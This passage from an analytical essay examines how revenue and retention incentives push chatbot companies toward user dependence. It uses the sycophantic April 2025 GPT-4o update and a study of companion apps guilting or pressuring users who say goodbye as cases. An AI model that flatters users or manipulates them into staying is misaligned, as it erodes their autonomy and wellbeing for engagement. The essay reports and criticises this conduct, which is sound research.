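Revenue per user also varies widely between countries. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* gives the example of the image-sharing site Pinterest, which earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents per user elsewhere. If ChatGPT's ads follow the same pattern, a dependent user in Brazil is worth little to advertisers. The article also reports that OpenAI plans to make roughly $110 billion from free users by 2030, with advertising probably playing a large role, so the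 value of an extra question may rise.

Owen's questions are well suited to ads. One of OpenAI's mock-ups showed an ad for hot sauce below recipes for a dinner party, and the company's August announcement described ChatGPT to advertisers under the heading "Where decisions take shape". But OpenAI said in January that ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. If Owen talks about feeling lonely, OpenAI earns nothing directly from the conversation, though it may bring him back the next day with a question about dinner. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI more reason to encourage everyday reliance than emotional reliance.

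OpenAI has promised not to act on this incentive. Its advertising principles include "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and a commitment to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) predicted that OpenAI would find the pledge about time harder to keep than its other advertising promises. Even if OpenAI keeps that pledge, it charges advertisers by the view or click, not by the minute, so it could make every conversation shorter and still earn more if people asked about more things.

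As of February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of ads, according to AINews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. Without ads, Anthropic has one less reason to want Owen to ask more questions, but it still has a reason to want him to renew his subscription.

### Companion apps

A companion app can profit from attachment more directly, by charging for a romantic mode, a longer memory of past conversations or extra messages. Someone who cares about the character has more reason to buy these. Suppose an app charges $10 a month, spends $3 of that serving each subscriber and keeps 80% of its subscribers from month to month. A typical subscriber is worth $35. A subscriber who is attached enough to renew 90% of the time, and to spend another $5 a month on extras that cost almost nothing to supply, is worth $120.

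One large companion business looks much less lucrative in its real accounts. Replika and Character.AI belong to private companies, which don't have to publish such figures, but MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, disclosed its own in a draft prospectus for the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax runs a companion app called Talkie, known in China as Xingye, in which people talk to virtual characters.

| Talkie and Xingye | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
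|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $14.6m | $11.2m |
| Subscription revenue | $4.0m | $6.6m |
| Revenue from one-off purchases | $0.9m | $1.0m |
| Average monthly users | 14.7m | 20.1m |
| People who paid at least once | 0.59m | 1.39m |

Advertising brought in 60% of the app's revenue in 2025, down from 75% the year before, while one-off purchases brought in 5%. The average monthly user was worth about 94 cents over nine months, and those who paid spent an average of $5.44 in that time. A few may have spent far more, but one-off purchases made up too little of the revenue for the business to depend on them.

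Most users also seem to leave quickly. The app gained about 5.7 million new devices a month in 2025 and had 20 million active in an average month. If the audience had stayed the same size, 28% of it would have left each month. The audience was growing, so the true figure was probably closer to a quarter, which would mean an average stay of about four months. Many of those who left may have tried the app only once or twice, and the average could include a smaller group of devoted users who stayed longer.

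Serving all these people is expensive. In its financial accounts, MiniMax reports that its consumer products earned $38.0 million in the first nine months of 2025 and cost $36.2 million to deliver, which left a gross margin of 4.7%. More than 90% of the company's delivery costs across all its products were for computing. If people had used the consumer products slightly more without paying more or seeing more ads, a 5% rise in costs would have wiped out the gross profit. (These figures include a video generator, so the companion app alone may have done better or worse.)

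MiniMax still has reasons to want more use. It expects advertising to keep contributing to revenue as its audience and their engagement grow, and it says that feedback from a growing number of users helps it improve its products. It also spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, almost four times what its consumer products earned that year. Having spent that much to attract users, it has a strong reason to keep them, even if they aren't yet profitable.

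### Comparison with gambling

Gambling is an example of a business where no fixed price limits what one customer can spend. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed a year of records, up to June 2019, from 139,152 British accounts with seven online operators. It deliberately included many frequent gamblers, then weighted the results to represent all 10.2 million accounts.

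| Accounts, ranked by total stakes | Share of operators' net revenue | Minimum staked in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | £70,176 |
| Top 5% | 66.9% | £12,420 |
| Top 10% | 79.0% | £4,568 |
| Top 20% | 89.2% | £1,389 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.51% | – |

Net revenue is what customers staked minus what they won back. About 10% of customers finished the year ahead, so Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by stakes rather than losses. If they had ranked them by losses, the biggest losers would have appeared to supply more than 100% of the revenue, because their losses also covered other customers' winnings.

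Some concentration of revenue is normal in any business. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers supplied 67% of sales on average. Some heavy gamblers are also rich enough to afford their losses. A customer at the bottom of the top 20% typically lost around £100 in a year. But those in the top 1% typically lost a few thousand pounds, which many British households could not afford to lose year after year, and they supplied more than a third of the revenue.

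A subscription limits how much each chatbot user can spend. Everyone in the gambling data had staked their own money, so the fairest comparison is with paying chatbot users. If all subscribers pay $20, any 1% of them supply 1% of the revenue. If 2% pay $200 instead, the top 1% supply 8.5%, less than a quarter of the gambling figure.

Chatbot revenue looks far more concentrated if we count free users. On the February figures, fewer than 6% of ChatGPT's users supplied all of its consumer subscription revenue, and if they all paid the same, 1% of users supplied about 18% of it. But a subscription costs the same however much someone uses it, so a $20 payment isn't evidence of heavy use or harm.

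Because of this difference, protecting mildly dependent users can cost a company far more than protecting users in severe distress. Suppose a company has ten million subscribers with a lifetime value of $175 each, and 0.15% of them are in severe distress. If the company protected those 15,000 people and lost all of them as customers, it would give up $2.6 million. Suppose also that 10% of subscribers are mildly dependent, and that helping them lowers their retention from 92% to 90%. If serving costs stayed the same, the company would give up $35 million.

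A gambling company is in nearly the opposite position. It could lose the lighter half of its customers and very little revenue, but effective limits on the top 1% would threaten more than a third of its revenue. As we saw earlier, the mildest group of gamblers with symptoms may suffer more harm in total than problem gamblers, but light gamblers in general bring in little money. Because a chatbot company charges a flat price, it can protect people like Ruth at little cost, but helping a large number of people like Owen could be expensive.

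How concentrated losses are depends on the product and the rules. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 1% of losing customers at Norway's state-owned operator accounted for 17.9% of losses. The study ranked people by losses, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the British one. The operator also sells many lottery tickets, which tend to attract fewer heavy spenders, and it caps each customer's losses at about €1,700 a month. If a chatbot company instead sold messages or virtual gifts one at a time with no upper limit, its most attached users could become by far its most valuable.

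### Why use can overstate value

Owen might keep up his habit even if it is not good for him. A company might argue that he would stop if it weren't, and economists often treat what people choose as evidence of what they value. But a person can want something at the moment of use that they would have decided against in advance. Past use can also increase the desire to use a product again, so that one lapse makes the next more likely. In either case, people value the product less than their hours of use suggest.

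In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both effects for social media. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and used an app to record screen time on the participants' Android phones. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

In one experiment, some participants were randomly offered $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of certain apps over three weeks. During those weeks, they cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than participants who hadn't been offered money, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less had apparently made people want them less, as we would expect if the apps were habit-forming.

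Separately, the researchers randomly gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override them. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them until the last weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for it, which suggests that many participants knew they had a self-control problem.

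The researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. The limits alone had cut use by 22 minutes a day, but using an app less today also weakens the habit and reduces use tomorrow. Taking this effect into account, they estimated that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This estimate depends on assumptions about demand and habits, although most of the alternatives they tried gave larger figures.

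The effect varied widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief by the same researchers, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants in the experiment and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Most people were in between, so at least on social media, unwanted use is not confined to a small group of addicts.

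It is harder to say how much this hurt them. Paying people to cut back raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The researchers put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. That falls within the $40 to $100 range where the right decision changed in the first section's example, but it is an average across all participants in a study of a different product.

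People can also overuse a product that benefits them overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans $20.3 billion a year, while individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. A company could truthfully cite the larger figures while still making money from time its users wish they hadn't spent on its product.

The 31% figure should not be applied to chatbots. The participants had all responded to a social media ad during a pandemic, and they were not typical of American adults (adjusting for their demographics made the estimate larger). The researchers also guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals, and a tool without that guidance would probably have had a smaller effect. More importantly, a social media feed keeps supplying new material until the user stops, while a chatbot mostly responds only when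 prompted. Much chatbot use is also for work, and people may want to increase that use.

Other parts of the result may apply better to chatbots. Someone who always asks a chatbot what to say may find it harder to decide alone and then ask more often, which economists call habit formation. Social pressure could also matter. The brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that some people stay on social media only because others do, and would prefer that the platforms did not exist. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot for their essays may be in the same position.

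Researchers could repeat the experiment with chatbot users, offering them a time limit and seeing who accepts it. But even a good version of the experiment could fail to detect Owen's dependence. His questions take only a few minutes a day, so a time limit might not prevent any of them. He might also decline the limit, because he is uneasy about how hard he now finds it to decide without asking, not the time he spends.

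## How the pursuit of retention changes what chatbots say

If a company keeps whichever version of its chatbot brings people back most often, and dependence is one reason they return, the chatbot can become more habit-forming without anyone at the company intending it.

### How dependence can grow without a plan

A company usually starts with a target, such as increasing the share of users who return each day. Engineers prepare several versions of the next update, and the company compares them in an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users and records what they do. The company then releases the version with the best results to everyone.

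Users' opinions can also affect the model earlier, during training, if the company rewards it for the kinds of answers people have given a thumbs-up. People often like to hear that they are right, so training on their ratings will make the model agree with them slightly more often. If some of them return more often as a result, the A/B test will record an improvement.

The test measures how many people come back, but not why. Suppose one version gives better answers and raises the share of users who return each day by 1 percentage point, while another flatters people and raises it by 1.5 points. The company will release the flattering version, and everyone involved may believe they picked the more helpful one.

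To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that each new version differs randomly from the current one in how useful it is and in how dependent it makes people. The two differences are unrelated, and each typically raises or lowers daily return by about 1 point (one standard deviation), so their combined effect has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. The best of five versions will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A company that tests five and releases the winner can therefore expect daily return to rise by about 1.6 points, half from usefulness and half from dependence. After five rounds, the expected rise is 8.2 points, including 4.1 points from dependence that nobody intended.

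If versions differed twice as much in usefulness as in dependence, dependence would account for only a fifth of the gain. The company could also measure dependence separately and reject any version that increased it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

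OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

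OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each signal, but invented ones show how this can happen.

| | Score on main signal | Score on user ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal favours the frank answer throughout, but training makes the flattering answer more likely once user ratings count for more than a third of the total.

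OpenAI picked the handful of candidates for the update that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried them on a small number of users. The most successful was a version employees called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company ran before a launch measured sycophancy. (Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.) OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

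Before HH's release, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. The team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. In its own, milder account, OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but adds that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against good test results, and launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

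The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

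The replacement was a version from late March that employees called GG, and it was sycophantic too. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. So within four days OpenAI had removed the flattery that embarrassed it, but a milder form remained in the default model until GPT-5 replaced that model in August.

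OpenAI also treated the two kinds of harm differently when deciding whether to launch a model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but it reviewed the model's general behaviour less formally. A bad answer to Ruth might well have stopped the update, but OpenAI launched it despite its tendency to tell Owen that all his ideas were good. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before every launch and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

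This is strong evidence that training on users' approval can produce sycophancy, because OpenAI reached that diagnosis itself and had an incentive to prefer a less embarrassing one. The evidence that a retention target was responsible is weaker. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, not that they came back the next day, and neither account says that OpenAI used return visits in training. Return visits instead affected which version OpenAI chose. HH also differed from the other versions in several ways, so people may have returned to it because it was better at coding or remembered more about them. OpenAI withdrew it too quickly for anyone to learn whether it made people more dependent.

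### OpenAI's usage targets

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. This was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the message, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

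This goal is consistent with OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent, and with the remark in its August 2025 post that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The number of people who open ChatGPT on a given day can rise without anyone staying longer.

If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users who each use it on an average of 3.5 days a week, it has 400 million users on an average day. To reach 420 million, OpenAI could attract another 40 million weekly users with the same habits, or it could persuade its existing users to come back on one extra day about every six weeks. That extra day counts toward a daily-use target whether it comes from someone who has started learning Spanish or from Owen, who has another invitation to answer.

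OpenAI has also made at least one change that could reduce dependence. In its August post, the company promised that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT would help them think the question through instead of giving an answer. That would help people like Owen keep making their own decisions, but OpenAI announced the change only for high-stakes personal decisions, and most of Owen's are minor.

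Some employees saw the risk years earlier. In 2020, OpenAI supplied the language model behind the companion app Replika. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was alarmed that vulnerable people were relying on the app. She told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company that did not plan to make people dependent therefore has only a partial defence.

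### What companion apps say when users leave

Outsiders can rarely see clearly how general-purpose chatbots try to keep users. Companion apps are easier to study because some people say goodbye to a character before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens after these farewells. They first searched three collections of real chatbot conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share exceeded 50% among some of the longest conversations.

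The researchers then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two people independently judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss or ignoring the farewell.

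| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, 37.4% of the replies from the first five apps were manipulative, which is the figure that news reports and the paper's summary emphasise. With Flourish included, the average is 31.2%. Only the companions' replies were real, although the paper describes the messages they answered as "real farewells". The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer if the user left, and 13% used language of physical restraint.

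The way the apps make money does not clearly explain the differences between them. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion can politely let people leave, but it is a single app. Among the other five, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, and they had the two highest rates and the lowest.

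Some of the manipulation may have come from users rather than the companies. De Freitas and colleagues talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Character.AI advertises that users create its characters, and someone may have written a possessive boyfriend because they wanted one. The researchers leave open whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or somewhere else. A company that ranks characters by popularity could still promote clingy ones without asking for them.

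To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion called Jessie with GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. They then told each person to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

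| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The neutral reply was slightly cooler in the second experiment.)

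The most effective reply was the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. It raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60, more than 15 times as many. The ratio is so large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye wrote almost nothing more. In absolute terms, the hint added three or four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

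Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had refused to let them go. An app that measures engagement by counting messages would include these repeated goodbyes.

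These experiments probably exaggerate some effects and miss others. Participants were paid to talk to Jessie and left when the researchers told them to, so few had their own reasons to leave. The researchers didn't check whether participants would have come back the next day. The figures for leaving the app also measure intentions, which people formed after reading a single exchange with a fictional app.

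### When short-run and long-run retention conflict

The reply in which Jessie grabs the user's arm made sessions 47 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye did, but it also raised people's intention to stop using the app by 28 points. A company that judged the reply by session length would keep it, but one that judged it by renewals might not.

The same conflict can affect lifetime value. Take the earlier subscriber with a monthly margin of $14 and a 90% chance of renewing each month, who is worth $140. Suppose that a clingier chatbot raises the chance of a first renewal to 93%, but people then tire of it, and only 88% renew in each later month. The subscriber is now worth

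14 + 0.93 × 14 / 0.12 = $122.50.

A one-month test would show retention rising by three percentage points. If the company released the new version because of that result, it would lose $17.50 per subscriber.

A profit-seeking company therefore has good reason to run longer tests and to distrust anything that only delays users from leaving. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness. This commercial incentive to treat users better supports the companies' argument that their interests and their users' interests converge over time.

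However, this incentive works only when users notice the harm. Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say was by far the most effective tactic. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly increase their intention to leave or criticise the app. And if Owen becomes more dependent on his chatbot, he may be more likely to renew both next month and next year, so a longer test would make the change look even better.

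Even severe harm can look like success in usage data. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to last longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. But companies now look for such conversations separately, as OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and mania show.

### Whether users want sycophancy

How hard retention pushes companies towards sycophancy depends on whether users actually want it. Two sets of experiments appear to give opposite answers.

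*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that people prefer sycophantic answers. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it 8% to 9% more. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. An experiment with 804 people who read about hypothetical conflicts gave similar results.

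Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. They reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Sycophancy made participants less willing to apologise and, as we saw earlier, it may also make people less satisfied with their friends and family. The researchers conclude that the feature that causes the harm also drives engagement, so developers have little incentive to remove it.

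*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for more sycophancy. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to save, how much money to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Before some decisions, they talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot either behaved like an ordinary one or had an extra instruction to make people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

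The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. With the instruction, people found the chatbot less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this result was only marginally significant. These effects were tiny, and the quality of the model mattered much more than flattery. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o increased the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points.

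The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of conversation | A conflict in which the user may be at fault | Mostly economic decisions and estimates |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | Treats the user as in the wrong | Similar to ordinary chatbots |
| More sycophantic chatbot | Similar to ordinary chatbots | More sycophantic than any of the other models tested |
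| Measure of demand | Stated willingness to use it again | Choice of chatbot for a later task, which sometimes took effect |
| Effect of more sycophancy | Demand rises | Demand falls slightly |

Both studies tested something like today's products against an alternative. Cheng and colleagues compared them with a chatbot that condemned the user, which people unsurprisingly disliked, but did not test one that weighed both sides fairly. Conlon and Schwardmann compared them with an even more flattering chatbot. The results are compatible if people want only a limited amount of validation and companies have already found roughly the level people like best.

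This would be good news for anyone who wants less sycophancy, because a small move away from the most popular level reduces demand only slightly. Suppose demand falls with the square of the distance from that level. If users' favourite is the ordinary chatbot's 62%, the increase to 77% lowers demand by 1.5 percentage points, as in the experiment, and a reduction to an even-handed 50% would lower it by about 0.9 points. If their favourite is 66%, the reduction would lower demand by 3.2 points. Nobody knows where the favourite level is or whether the curve has this shape, but a company could find out by testing a more even-handed version on some of its users.

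Companies do not seem to be competing to make their chatbots more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance did not grow significantly across models released since 2024. If the slight rise they found continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's most flattering chatbot. The comparison covers only first replies, mostly from models running under the researchers' own instructions, so it can't show what happens in a long conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user, or in a companion app.

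OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that the incentive is stronger than these small effects imply. Users preferred the flattering HH in an A/B test, and Turley later complained that the less validating GPT-5 wasn't connecting with them. Neither comparison isolates sycophancy, since the models differed in many other ways. But OpenAI's users could talk about anything, including their own lives, where praise is probably more welcome than in an answer about tax. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have more influence when the topic is closer to people's identity or self-esteem.

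Even if companies removed all sycophancy, they could still profit from Owen's dependence. Participants in the economic experiment most wanted to talk to the chatbot about complex decisions and questions with a correct answer, and they tended to choose it for tasks where they later found it useful. Owen would have an even better reason to keep asking a chatbot about every invitation if its advice were honest and sensible.

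## Which harms damage a company's reputation

A company that would lose money by making Owen less dependent might still do it to avoid bad publicity, but only if a case like his could attract any.

### What reporters can use

In June 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that a mother was suing OpenAI over her daughter's death. The headline alone contains a victim, a quotable conversation and a clear sequence of events. A child's death attracts even more attention. In a letter to Anthropic on the Senate HELP Committee's website, Senator Bill Cassidy wrote that teenagers had killed themselves after AI platforms influenced them, and singled out a 14-year-old. The committee covers health and education. Anthropic received the letter even though the best-known lawsuits over teenagers' deaths concern ChatGPT and Character.AI.

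Owen's case has none of these features, because any harm comes from how often he asks, which no single conversation reveals.

However, a harm can embarrass a company even without a victim. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o became notorious because anyone could post a screenshot of its absurd flattery, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, though no death, child or lawsuit was involved. Sycophancy can therefore damage a company's reputation when it is blatant enough to quote, but dependence on good advice is harder to expose this way because screenshots of it look harmless.

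The first section's table assumed that a company expects to pay $50,000 for each severe case and $1 for each mild one. Ignoring lawsuits, suppose that each news story costs the company $5 million in lost business. If one severe case in 100 becomes a story, the expected cost is $50,000 per case. The $1 figure for mild dependence would require only one case in 5 million to become a story. At that rate, 100,000 mildly dependent users would give the company about a 2% chance of any story.

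But a story about mild dependence could report on a study rather than a person. If researchers showed convincingly that 100,000 users were mildly dependent, and the resulting story cost the company $5 million, that would be $50 per user. In the first section's example, the fix became profitable once the expected cost rose above $40. One credible study could therefore make the fix profitable even when thousands of individual cases could not, provided that the company expected the story and could prevent it by acting first.

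The $5 million figure is invented, and the actual damage from bad publicity is hard to see in user numbers. ChatGPT's audience kept growing in 2026 despite many lawsuits and critical stories. It might have grown faster without them, but people did not leave in large numbers. Politicians and regulators may matter more. Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's record on user safety, data and child protection in June 2026, days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that several states had sent the company a subpoena.

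### Sympathy for a single victim

Psychologists have studied the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to care more about one identified person than about an anonymous group. In a 2007 study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic invited people to donate to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. Those who read about one young girl gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of people.

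Later research suggests that the effect is much weaker. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average correlation of only 0.05. If half of all participants donated, that would correspond to 52.5% of those who read about an identified victim and 47.5% of the others. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, in which Maier and colleagues found no effect. They also reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, and the average correlation fell to 0.002 after they allowed for journals' preference for positive results.

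The effect may still be larger in the cases that concern chatbot companies. The 2016 meta-analysis found it mainly in studies with a single victim, or with details such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the situation. News stories about a teenager's suicide often have a single young victim and a photograph. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, also found that larger groups of victims tended to attract less help. But all this research is about helping victims, so it doesn't show how angry people will be with a company.

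Special sympathy for individuals also isn't needed to explain why Ruth gets more attention than Owen. Her possible death is far worse than his indecision, and her family could show what happened to her. Even a reporter without that sympathy would find it hard to write about a harm that nobody can document.

### Incidents and safeguards since 2024

The tables below list the main incidents at Character.AI and OpenAI alongside the safeguards each company announced. The last column shows which people each safeguard mainly reaches.

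| Character.AI | Death, lawsuit or news | Safeguard | Mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, aged 14, kills himself | – | – |
| October 2024 | His mother sues | Pop-up with a crisis line | Users in crisis |
| | | Stricter content limits for minors | Minors |
| | | Notice after an hour of use | All users |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate model for teenagers; plans for parental controls | Minors |
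| March 2025 | – | Weekly activity reports for parents | Minors |
| September 2025 | More families sue, one over the death of a 13-year-old | – | – |
| October 2025 | – | Age checks, a daily time limit and then an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Minors |
| January 2026 | Company agrees to settle with several families | – | – |

| OpenAI | Death, lawsuit or news | Safeguard | Mainly reaches |
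|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | – | Training to refuse self-harm instructions and offer support | Users in crisis |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, kills himself; users separately mock the GPT-4o update | Withdrawal of the update | All users |
| June 2025 | New York Times reports on users with delusions | – | – |
| Early August 2025 | – | Break reminders; less directive answers about major personal decisions | All users |
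| Late August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | Plans for parental controls and easier access to emergency help | Minors; users in crisis |
| September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate | Parental controls; plan for age prediction | Minors |
| | | Routing of sensitive conversations to safer models | Users in crisis |
| October 2025 | – | Safer default model; routine tests for emotional reliance | Users in crisis; attached users |
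| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits | – | – |
| January 2026 | – | Wider use of age prediction | Minors |
| February 2026 | – | Final withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Attached users |
| June 2026 | Another mother sues; states investigate | – | – |
| October 2026 | – | Revised Model Spec, with human agency as one of five values | All users |

A dash means only that no major event belongs in that column. The October 2026 entry is also a statement about how models should behave, and it may or may not change what they do.

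The safeguards introduced alongside the lawsuits mostly apply to people in crisis and minors. Those that apply to everyone require little effort from the user or the company. Owen can dismiss a break reminder in a second, and he probably never sees one because his conversations are short. The strictest measure in either table, a ban on open-ended chat, applies only to minors.

OpenAI's stated priorities fit this pattern. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that its early safeguards had "prioritized acute self-harm", and that ChatGPT might not recognise danger in other forms, such as a sleepless user who feels invincible. When the company later expanded its work to other mental health problems, it started with psychosis and mania because their symptoms were so intense. In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that depression was common but reasoned that its work on suicide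 already covered the most acute cases.

### What the timing can prove

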